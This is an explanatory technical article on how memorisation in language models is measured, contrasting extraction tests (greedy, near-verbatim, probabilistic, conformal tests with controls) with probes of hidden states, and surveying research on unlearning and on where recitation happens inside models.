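# Verbatim and pattern-level memorisation in language models: what extraction tests and probes each detect

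## Two meanings of "the model has memorised this text"

Memorisation in a language model is the retention of particular texts from its training data. A language model learns by predicting how existing texts continue. Most of what it learns this way is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual form of a news report. Some is specific to single documents, and the model may then reproduce a software licence, a passage from a novel or somebody's phone number. Such reproduction has drawn particular attention because of its implications for privacy and copyright (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026, *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*).

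Researchers test for memorisation in two ways. They can give a model the opening of a training text and check whether it continues with the original wording. They can also test whether a classifier can pick out memorised texts using only the numbers the model computes while processing them. Either result may lead someone to write that "the model has memorised this text", but one can hold without the other.

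Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters, shows both kinds of memorisation on the MIT licence, a short legal notice that accompanies much open-source software. Given the licence's opening, the model continues it almost word for word. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a preprint whose claims changed between versions, Rupa and Andy (2026) also trained a classifier on the model's internal states for other memorised texts, then tested it on the MIT licence, which was not in the classifier's training data. In the model's last layer, the classifier made no errors in separating the licence from a control text that begins "Permission is explicitly denied" instead of "Permission is hereby granted".

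### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each item in the vocabulary is as the next token. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already in place:

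p(y₁, y₂, y₃, … | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and report the average per token. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and each nat below 0 divides the probability by about 2.7.

Rupa and Andy give Pythia-70M's mean log-probability on the MIT licence as −0.624 nats per token, against about −5.14 on held-out comparison text. This means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 54% on (geometric) average in the licence, and about 0.6% in the comparison text. These probabilities multiply over a passage, so at these averages a twenty-token stretch of the licence has a probability of about four in a million, and a stretch of the comparison text of the same length has a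 probability of about two in 10⁴⁵.

Four in a million is the chance of getting the passage by drawing each token at random according to its probability. The model can still reproduce the passage reliably under greedy decoding, where it always takes the most probable token. The correct token then only has to be more probable than any other at each step, and a token with a probability of 54% always is.

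The model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token between its input and its output, called the token's hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind Pythia and most other current language models, this vector starts as an embedding looked up for the token, and each layer then adds its output. The running sum is called the residual stream. Depth is the number of layers that have contributed so far, so depth 0 is the embedding, and depth 6 is the sum after the last layer in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger model that Rupa and Andy also studied, the vector has 1,024 coordinates.

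The model computes next-token probabilities from the last of these hidden states. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write the first step as V = WR + b, where R is the hidden state, W and b are learned weights, and V holds one score for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's hidden states. It multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights are separate from W and play no part in the model's predictions. The model's wording and the probe's label are therefore computed with different weights, and often from different layers, so they need not change together.

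The difference matters most for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that its behaviour, or ideally the whole model, is as it would be if chosen data, called the forget set, had not been in its training. In TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, the forget set consists of biographical facts about invented authors. For Pythia-70M, it could be the MIT licence alone. A developer could then report success either because the model no longer continues the licence or because a probe no longer detects it.

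Rupa and Andy criticise the major benchmarks, including TOFU and the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, for examining only what a model generates. They are largely right, but Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that the work behind WMDP also attached a linear probe to intermediate layers and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

### Wording, signature and recoverable content

In string-level memorisation, the model assigns a specific training text such a high probability that it can reproduce the wording exactly or almost exactly. Testers usually show this by extraction, in which they give the model a prefix, normally the text's opening, and compare its output with the true suffix. Anyone who has the original text can check the output against it.

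Extraction tests can miss memorised text. Cooper and colleagues treat a training sequence as memorised if the model gives it unusually high probability, and extraction as the narrower case where prompting reliably produces the sequence. Some strings also stay "hidden" until the prompt is long enough (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*).

A memorisation signature is a feature of hidden states that different memorised texts share. To look for one, Rupa and Andy trained a probe on all but one of their memorised texts and tested it on the remaining one. A probe that was not trained on the MIT licence can only succeed on it by using something the licence has in common with the other texts. At depth 6 of Pythia-70M, the probe scored a perfect 1.000 on six of the eight texts, including the MIT licence. The exceptions were the GPL (another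 software licence) and a Creative Commons text.

High probe accuracy alone does not show that the common feature is memorisation, because the memorised texts might also share words or a legal tone that their controls lack. Rupa and Andy therefore subtract the accuracy a probe reaches when the model has memorised neither of the two sets the probe must separate. In their models, the signature is strong among licences and formal English but weak or absent in memorised code and placeholder Latin.

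A signature indicates that a text is memorised but does not reveal its words. The probe outputs a single label for each hidden state, and the label is the same for the MIT licence as for the Apache licence, so nobody could reconstruct either document from it. The tester must already have the text, because the hidden states come from running the model on it. The result is closer to that of a membership inference attack, which detects whether a given example was in the training data, than to that of extraction. This can still be a privacy problem if the document is confidential, but it discloses less than the document's contents would. Rupa and Andy do not demonstrate an attack that turns the signature into text, and they leave open whether one is possible.

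Recoverable content is information in a model's hidden states from which a trained decoder can work out what a particular text or answer says. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from a forget set of news articles, a question about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation, a common method, LLaMA2-7B answers 2004, but a decoder that reads its hidden states at layer 28, three layers before the last, produces 2005.

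They call this decoder a generative probe. It starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output weights, and they train it to produce answers in words from the hidden states of one layer. They train it on one part of the forget set and evaluate it on the rest, so that it cannot score well by repeating answers from its training. Models unlearned with two other methods answered 2001 and 2000, and in both cases the probe again produced 2005. This question, which the researchers picked as an illustration, shows what kind of thing the probe recovers, but it proves little about how often this happens, and a year is a short answer that a decoder could hit by luck.

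The year 2005 is recoverable content, as distinct from the news article's wording or a signature that the article shares with other memorised texts. A decoder might recover the year even if no prompt makes the model produce a single sentence of the article, and even if memorised texts have no feature in common. A signature probe might label the article as memorised without revealing anything about any party. Pattern-level memorisation covers whatever a probe finds in hidden states, whether a signature or recoverable content, so a claim about it is clear only if it specifies which one the probe detected.

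### Other names, and another sense of "pattern"

"String-level" and "pattern-level" are descriptive labels, not established technical terms. The idea behind "string-level" is familiar in the literature. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls memorisation "a string-specific phenomenon" and contrasts it with the ability to generate unseen strings after learning the structure of a language. Researchers use several pairs of terms to distinguish a model's output from its internal representations. Rupa and Andy write of "behavioural" and "representational" removal, and Reisizadeh and colleagues of output suppression and representational erasure. Cooper and colleagues study "extractable" memorisation and add that their test does not estimate a model's total "latent" memorisation.

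These pairs overlap but are not synonyms. Latent memorisation, in the sense that Cooper and colleagues need, is whatever a model has encoded that a given prompt, decoding method or score fails to reveal, and it may include exact wording. Pattern-level memorisation requires a positive finding from a probe.

Another pair of terms can cause confusion because both concern the model's output rather than its hidden states. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes "discoverable" memorisation, where the tester prompts the model with text from its training set, from "extractable" memorisation, where the tester retrieves training data without access to that set.

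In this field, "pattern" can also mean the regularity of templated text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses "reconstruct" for the way models complete predictable boilerplate, and compares a language model to a person who remembers the general pattern of a passage and fills in the gaps. A model can do this for text it has never seen. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 models passages from the Pile, a large text collection that was not their training data, and the models still completed about 6% correctly. These were mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the Pile completed 40%.

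In "pattern-level memorisation", the pattern is a regularity in the model's hidden states, whatever the text looks like. "Pattern" can also refer to templated wording, which is common in licences and code. Someone might say that Pythia-70M has learned the "pattern" of the MIT licence and mean only that legal boilerplate is easy to predict. Templated wording still complicates both measurements, because predictable text can have a high probability without being memorised, and a probe can detect a common legal style instead of memorisation.

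### Recited or not, decodable or not

Recitation and decodability are separate properties, so four combinations are possible for any model and text. The table treats each property as either present or absent, although both are matters of degree. Whether a model "recites" a text depends on the prompts tried, and whether the text "decodes" depends on the probe and the depth at which it is applied. For a forget set of questions and answers, such as the one with the stag party, "recites the text" means "gives the correct answer".

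| | A probe decodes a signature or content | The probe decodes neither |
|---|---|---|
| **The model recites the text** | The wording comes out on prompting, and the hidden states carry a readable trace | The wording comes out on prompting, but the probe finds no trace |
| **The model does not recite the text** | Prompting fails, but the hidden states carry a readable trace | Prompting fails, and the probe finds no trace |

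The MIT licence in the original Pythia-70M belongs in the top left cell. Unlearning with the licence as the forget set is meant to move it to the bottom right. The licence should also be there for a comparable model that never trained on it, provided the probe responds to memorisation rather than just to the licence's words.

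## How extraction tests measure recitation

To test whether a model recites a text, a researcher splits a passage from the model's training data into a prefix and a suffix, commonly of 50 tokens each. The researcher gives the model the prefix, has it generate as many tokens as the suffix contains, and compares the output with the suffix. The result depends on which passages the researcher picks, the length of the prefix, the method for selecting tokens and how close a match has to be.

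Extraction tests usually follow a definition that Carlini and colleagues gave in 2022. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when it receives p and decodes greedily. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable with four words of context if the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789". In their experiments, s was always 50 tokens long, about 25 words on average in their data.

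Running this test on the whole of the Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers drew samples. One sample deliberately included as many passages that occur hundreds of times in the collection as passages that occur only a few times. On this sample, a model with 6 billion parameters reproduced 33% of suffixes after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. These figures show how much prefix length matters, but they do not estimate how much of the training data the model has memorised. The researchers claim only that it has memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

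They also found considerably more memorised text when they searched the whole training set for the model's output, instead of comparing it only with the prompt's original suffix. This search required too much computation to use in their other experiments.

### Near copies

Under the 2022 definition, an output with 49 of 50 tokens correct is a failure. A more lenient score is the fraction of positions in the suffix where the model's token matches the original, which gives the same output 0.98. This score can still be too harsh. If the model inserts an extra token at the fifth position and recites everything else faithfully, all the later tokens are one place out of line, and the score can drop to 4 out of 50, or 0.08.

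The Levenshtein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. In the example it is 2, because deleting the extra token and adding the missing one at the end restores the original. In near-verbatim extraction, the tester accepts any output within a fixed distance of the suffix, for example five edits in 50 tokens.

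In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues argue against relying on exact matching. An exact-match test misses memorised text if the model changes a comma or a spelling, although a reader would recognise the text at once. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that, for greedy decoding, Ippolito and colleagues found substantially more memorised sequences once they counted near copies.

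### The probability of a full copy

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so the test can only succeed or fail, and it can miss text that the model would reproduce under sampling. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and LLaMA 1 13B. The greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, so the exact test fails. With sampling, the model produces the exact suffix with a probability of 0.1431, about once in seven attempts.

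Probabilistic extraction computes this probability as the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. One run of the model over the prefix and the true suffix, known as teacher forcing, gives all 50 factors, so the tester does not need to sample. Researchers often compute the product under top-k decoding with k = 40, in which the model samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top 40, the whole suffix has a probability of zero.

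Suppose the suffix's 50 tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.9. The probability p of generating the full suffix is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance of at least one full copy in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 580 attempts. For small p, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts.

The number of attempts needed is very sensitive to the mean probability per token. Four attempts are enough at a mean of 0.99, but more than 10¹⁵ would be needed at 0.5. Greedy decoding might still recite the passage on the first attempt in all three cases.

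The probability can also include near copies. In the *Gatsby* example, two other continuations that differ only slightly from the book have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. Adding these to the probability of the exact suffix gives a chance of at least 0.3579 of producing a recognisable copy. The full total would include every sequence close enough to the suffix, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² sequences differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two positions. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

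Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use a form of beam search, which needs less computation. At each step, the search extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step it keeps all 800. The probabilities of those within the permitted distance add up to a lower bound on the probability of generating a near copy, because the search may have missed some near copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

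A passage counted as extracted if the model's probability of reproducing it was at least 0.001. By this standard, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, reproduced 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly and 2.57% exactly or nearly exactly. For some passages, the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a near copy was above 0.85.

### Predictable text

A model can also produce a passage from its training data because the passage is easy to predict. GPT-2 models completed about 6% of passages from the Pile without having trained on it. Carlini and colleagues used these models to check whether larger models memorise more or just predict better. The success rate of models trained on the Pile rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, while GPT-2's did not grow with size, so better prediction could not account for the rise.

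Some prompts make almost any text easy to produce. Cooper and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B passages in the prompt and asked it to repeat them word for word. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and for 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen. Anyone who tested only the first group might have reported a high extraction rate, even though the model was copying from the prompt.

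In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a well-known 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. Although they had loosened the success criterion slightly and the prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of its words, the result shows that success with this method does not prove memorisation.

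### Matched controls and the conformal test

Cooper and colleagues deal with predictability by running every extraction test on controls as well. A control is a passage that the model did not train on but that otherwise resembles the passages under test, with the same source, format and length. The tester uses the same prompts, decoding and scoring for both. Whatever makes text easy to produce without memorisation should then raise the scores of the controls too. (Probes need controls for the same reason.)

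The comparison gives a p-value for each candidate, meaning each passage under test. With N controls, it is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If 3 of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 4/100. If the candidate, like the controls, was not in the training data, and the tester chose it in the same way, its score is another draw from the same distribution. It is then equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks, so its probability of reaching the top four is at most 4%. Statisticians call this a conformal test, and it works for any distribution of scores.

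The tester sets an acceptable false-positive rate in advance and claims memorisation only if the p-value does not exceed it. With 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, the candidate must score higher than the fifth-highest control. The strictest limit that 5,000 controls allow is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%, so a stricter limit needs more controls.

The limit applies to each candidate separately. With 5,000 controls, a tester who wants at most a 5% chance of making any false claim can test no more than 250 candidates under the standard correction for multiple tests.

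The test's reliability depends on its controls. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test produces too many false claims of memorisation. If some of the controls were in the training data, the threshold is too high and the test misses memorised passages. This second error is safer than the first when the aim is to prove memorisation, but more dangerous when the aim is to show that a text is gone from the model.

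### What the test found on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Every prefix had 50 tokens, and each suffix had 10 or 50.

With 10-token suffixes and greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate was 1.84%, which is the share of controls it reproduced, calculated with one added to the count as in the p-value. About 24% of the apparent extractions would therefore be expected even if the model had never seen the passages. All 5,000 candidates were in the training data, so a "false positive" here is a passage wrongly counted as memorised. The comparison does not show which reproduced passages the model had memorised and which it had only predicted.

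With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. That 0.04% was a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. With one-token suffixes, the model was right for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

The same pattern appears when the score is a probability instead of a success or failure. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token suffix needs only about nine in a million, an average of 0.79 per token. Short suffixes produce many more matches, but after subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues could claim memorisation for 1.06% of passages with short suffixes and 2.64% with long ones.

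A careful search found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest limit, where the highest-scoring control alone sets the threshold. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because entries from 2024 are more likely to be about new people and events. The model generally knows less about these, which could make the entries harder to predict than older ones. Matching by date cannot rule this out.

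### Memorisation of whole books

A test of how much of a single book a model has memorised has no population of passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compared four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with books the same authors published after its training cutoff. They moved a window through each book in small steps and computed the probability of every 50-token suffix given the 50 tokens before it.

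The researchers first removed passages that the later book had taken from older sources. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They then rounded the later book's highest remaining score up to the next power of ten and used the result as the threshold for the earlier book.

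| Book in the training data | Threshold for 50 tokens | Mean probability per token at the threshold | Share of the book above the threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.29 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.33 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.33 | effectively none | effectively none |

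A threshold of 10⁻²⁷ over 50 tokens amounts to a mean probability of about 0.29 per token. That probability is unremarkable for a single token but hard to sustain over 50 tokens of a novel. No passage of the author's own new prose in *Sunrise on the Reaping* reached the threshold.

These thresholds have no guaranteed error rate. Each is the maximum from one control book, and the windows are not independent draws because neighbouring ones share most of their text. Another book by the same author might have produced a higher maximum. The last column suggests that a higher threshold would not change much for the first three books, since most of the text above the threshold remains above it when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

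A passage can clear the threshold and still be practically impossible to obtain by sampling. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of getting a copy, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text "extractably memorised" only if it clears the threshold and a tester can obtain it in a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if near copies count.

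Beam search sometimes extracts a passage better than random sampling does. For the same book, it recovered 10.4% of the text exactly, using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage. This included 1.8% of the book that sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts.

The rest of the text above the threshold is memorised in Cooper and colleagues' sense, but it counts as string-level memorisation only if some prompt or decoding method can make the model reproduce the wording.

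### Completing text that was never in the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, raised a more basic difficulty with extraction tests. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and tested whether each model could produce the next 25 tokens when given the first 25 tokens of each training document. They deleted every 50-token sequence the model completed from the training data, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

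A large part of the explanation is that the filter removed only exact copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the design with the model OLMo-2-1B. The sequences that this model completed include many licences and other boilerplate, such as a notice that begins "Copyright 2013 the original author or authors". Deleting every exact copy of such a notice would leave any copy with a different year in place.

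When Liu and colleagues also deleted sequences that matched only in part, the share of completions fell from about 40% to about 1%. They attribute the completions that remained after filtering to near-duplicates, shorter overlaps that the filter left in place, and text that a model can infer, such as counting sequences.

They also produced such completions on purpose by fine-tuning models on data that shared no run of n tokens with a chosen text, for a given n, but contained shorter pieces of it. The models learned to complete all six texts tested. By the usual definition, which is based on shared runs of tokens, none of these texts was in the training data.

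Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text is effectively a training text. If a licence appears in the training data a thousand times with different years, completing it with yet another year is still memorisation. They add that a model's ability to complete some unseen texts does not undermine a claim based on matched controls, because the controls measure how often this happens.

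The reply is convincing for near-duplicates and predictable text, and Liu and colleagues explain their own results in largely the same way. They mainly criticise defining membership in the training data by shared runs of tokens, and they distinguish completing a text from extracting it, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

Texts assembled from short pieces are harder to deal with. A model fine-tuned on such pieces could complete the full text far more often than any ordinary control, even though its training data never contained a near copy. A tester would then be right that the wording came from training but wrong to conclude that the model had seen the whole text. This mainly matters where someone has reason to manipulate the training data.

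The 40% result also matters for unlearning, where the standard for complete removal is a never-trained reference, a comparable model that did not train on the forget set. If developers build this reference by deleting only exact copies of the forget set from the training data, it may still recite many of the texts. An unlearned model could then match the reference and still recite them.

### What a failed test leaves open

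When a model reproduces a long passage that matched controls almost never yield, the tester has good evidence of memorisation, but the tester learns much less from a failure to reproduce it. The conformal test limits false claims of memorisation but not the amount of memorised text it misses, so a score below the threshold supports no conclusion about the passage.

The Wikipedia experiment shows how much the measured rate of recitation depends on the method. With the same model, passages and 50-token prefixes, greedy decoding reproduced 0.74% of the suffixes, while about 2.7% had a probability above the threshold set by the controls. Greedy decoding alone would have missed most of the suffixes above that threshold. A longer prefix might have revealed more, as it did for Carlini and colleagues. They concluded that a proper audit probably requires prompting the model with its own training data.

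Developers may also train deployed models to refuse requests for protected or private text. A refusal counts as a failed extraction, but the model may still reproduce the memorised text when given a prompt that does not trigger the refusal. A tester who gets no copy can therefore report only that none appeared with the prompts, decoding method and number of attempts used.

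## How a memorised text is produced inside the model

Whether a developer can remove a memorised text without affecting a model's other output depends on how the model produces that text. If a few weights are used only for that text, the developer can change just those weights. If the model uses the same weights for ordinary prose, a change that stops it from reproducing the text will probably affect other output too. Researchers have found evidence for both mechanisms, much of it in small models.

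Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. Some studies have traced memorised text to attention heads, and others to MLPs.

### A model that has seen the text and one that has not

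Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models that differ only in whether they have seen certain texts. They took partly trained versions of Pythia and continued training each one twice, once as a control and once with the same data except that, at regular intervals, they replaced a little of it with 256-token texts that had appeared on the internet after the Pile was compiled.

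In a pair of models with 160 million parameters, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of the roughly 2,000 tokens examined from 120 recited passages, although it had never seen those passages. Recitation is therefore partly ordinary prediction, even when no unexposed model would produce the whole passage.

Huang and colleagues tested what the other tokens depend on by replacing the hidden state of one prefix token, at one layer, with a hidden state from unrelated text and checking whether the model still produced the memorised token. The model still produced some tokens after every such swap, and these tended to follow from grammar, as a closing bracket follows from an opening one. The tokens that did depend on the prefix mostly depended on hidden states in the middle layers, which encode more abstract features than individual words. No single hidden state in the prefix determined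 the whole passage.

They also copied hidden states from the exposed model into the control. Copying the last layer's hidden state made the control produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases, but no copied state made it produce four in a row with any regularity. For each attention or MLP layer, they then compared copying the layer's output with copying only its input, which leaves the control's own weights to compute the output:

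R = (p_input − p_baseline) / (p_output − p_baseline)

Here p is the share of cases in which the control produces the memorised token, and the baseline copies neither the input nor the output of the layer being tested. If R is 1, the control's weights work as well for reciting the text as the weights trained on it. R was above 0.5 in most layers but about 0.3 in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, so these layers probably hold some of what the exposed model learned about the texts.

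Later Pythia checkpoints memorised longer stretches of text than earlier ones, even when Huang and colleagues had shuffled the tokens into nonsense. In most comparisons, the models memorised less of the shuffled texts than of the originals. This difference is evidence against the idea that a model simply looks a text up by its unusual wording, since shuffled text is full of unusual wording. It doesn't explain why a better language model should also memorise nonsense better.

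In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, which have no grammar to exploit. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and the models learned the second set much faster than the first. The models had apparently acquired a reusable way of memorising.

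In single-layer models, the attention heads seem to hold the part of memorisation that can be reused for different sequences. Models trained on one set of sequences and then on a second could no longer predict the first. When Nguyen and colleagues restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance again. The MLP therefore held information about particular sequences, which the model could still use after its attention heads had been trained on other data.

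A linear classifier could also use the attention output to identify which of 1,000 new sequences the model was processing, with an accuracy above 80%. A probe can therefore identify a text from hidden states even if the model has never memorised it, so the probe's success alone does not show memorisation.

### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for specific components responsible for recitation in GPT-Neo 125M. They compared 442 passages that the model recites perfectly for 50 tokens with 12,422 passages where it gets at most the first 10 tokens right. They had filtered out passages containing words such as "license" and "copyright", so their results do not directly cover texts like the MIT licence.

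They first replaced single tokens in the prefix. In one passage, changing the word "email" shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. On average, though, such changes disrupted continuations of memorised passages less than those of other passages.

Stoehr and colleagues then computed gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. For memorised passages, the gradients were concentrated in the lower layers, and one attention head, head 2 in layer 1, stood out. This head gives more attention to rarer tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency. The researchers suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a key for retrieving the rest.

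To test whether the weights with the largest gradients matter for recitation, researchers tried to make the model unlearn passages by changing only the top 0.1% of them. Ten training steps on these weights worked at least as well as ten steps on all the weights, while changing a random 0.1% failed. This shows that the selected weights matter for recitation, but not that they store the text, since weights that help retrieve it can also have large gradients. The edits also often changed the model's output on other passages, and a second method of locating components, which swaps hidden states between texts, pointed to different parts of the model.

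Later work has not settled on a location either. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Menta and colleagues in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation while preserving performance. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each attention head's output in turn with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and ranked the heads by how much they mattered for reciting a text.

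In Pythia-12B, the most important fifth of the heads overlapped by 68% on average between two texts of the same kind, where overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Between different kinds of text, such as code and prose, the overlap was only 15%, compared with 11% for two random selections. No head in Pythia-12B was in the top fifth for every kind of text, but about 1.4% of heads in OLMo 3 32B were. Chen and colleagues infer that these shared heads serve memorisation itself. However, they ranked the heads only on memorised texts, so the shared heads might be necessary for generating any text.

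The important heads were in similar layers within a model family but in different layers across families. The importance of head 2 in layer 1 may therefore be specific to GPT-Neo and not hold for language models in general.

### Starting and sustaining a recitation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied the same GPT-Neo model but looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that reproduce most of a behaviour when the rest of the model receives activity from a contrasting text. They required circuits to reproduce at least 85% of the full effect. They ranked the connections with a gradient-based approximation because testing each of the roughly 32,500 would take far more computation.

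They began with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recites perfectly, and shortened each prefix until the model departed from the original. One shortened prefix says that Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer. The original sentence ends there with a full stop, but the model predicts "who". From such points they built two tests:

- For starting a recitation, they paired the prefix with a similar text that the model has not memorised but after which it does predict the full stop. They looked for connections that switch the prediction from "who" to the full stop when they carry activity from the second text.
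- For sustaining a recitation, they gave the model the same prefix followed either by the memorised token or by the model's own choice. They looked for connections that account for whether it then continues with the memorised text.

The smallest circuit for starting had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the smallest for sustaining had 14. The starting circuit also worked in the sustaining test, where disrupting it reduced the model's accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. But in the starting test, the sustaining circuit of 14 connections had only 41% of the full effect, and even a larger sustaining circuit of 141 connections had only 73%.

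Disrupting either circuit could also stop recitation outside Wikipedia. On web pages, for example, disrupting the circuit of 14 connections reduced accuracy on the memorised token from 90% to about 5%. Restoring recitation was much harder. When the researchers fed activity from the memorised path into a model that had left that path, the reported accuracies outside Wikipedia stayed below 24%.

The size of these circuits depends heavily on the measurement. When Lasy and colleagues scored the memorised token by itself, instead of its lead over the model's own choice, the smallest circuit for starting had 1,923 connections. The small circuits also performed poorly when they replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from the paired text. They expected this because such replacements put the model in states it never normally reaches, but the findings therefore depend on the chosen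 pairs.

Another weakness of the starting test is that the circuit might carry a general preference for ending the sentence, because the activity that produces the full stop comes from a text the model has not memorised. The sustaining test is less open to this objection because both of its texts share the memorised prefix.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small part of the model triggers recitation, while the text is stored across much of the model. This would explain why they could stop recitation by intervening on a few connections, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found memorised passages hard to disrupt. Neither experiment tests whether the text is stored this widely, and both used a single model with 125 million parameters.

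### Regularities in what models memorise

If recitation relies on general language ability, some texts should be easier to memorise than others. Chen and colleagues found that code and other strictly formatted text made up 74% of the sequences that Pythia-12B had memorised, while free prose made up less than 9%. Within a model family, the share of prose generally grew with model size. In OpenLLaMA, it rose from 22% at 3 billion parameters to 28% at 13 billion. The researchers suggest that better language ability helps larger models memorise prose.

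Models can often recite a memorised text from only part of the usual prefix. Chen and colleagues tested recitation with 32-token prefixes, then looked for the fewest prefix tokens that still produced the same 32-token continuation. For Pythia and the StarCoder family of coding models, fewer than 16 were often enough. A developer who blocks recitation after the full prefix may therefore leave shorter prompts that still produce the text.

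In *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled and edited the prefixes used as prompts and found that recitation of memorised text declined in proportion to the size of the change. Larger Pythia models were no more robust to these changes than smaller ones.

The way memorisation proceeds during training also suggests that it depends on regularities that texts share. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers for several passes over mixtures of datasets. The models memorised the datasets in separate bursts and in a consistent order. Panwar and colleagues conclude that each dataset has its own underlying patterns, and that a model memorises the texts as it learns these patterns. Patterns that were easy to learn tended to help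 with unseen data as well, while more complex ones did not.

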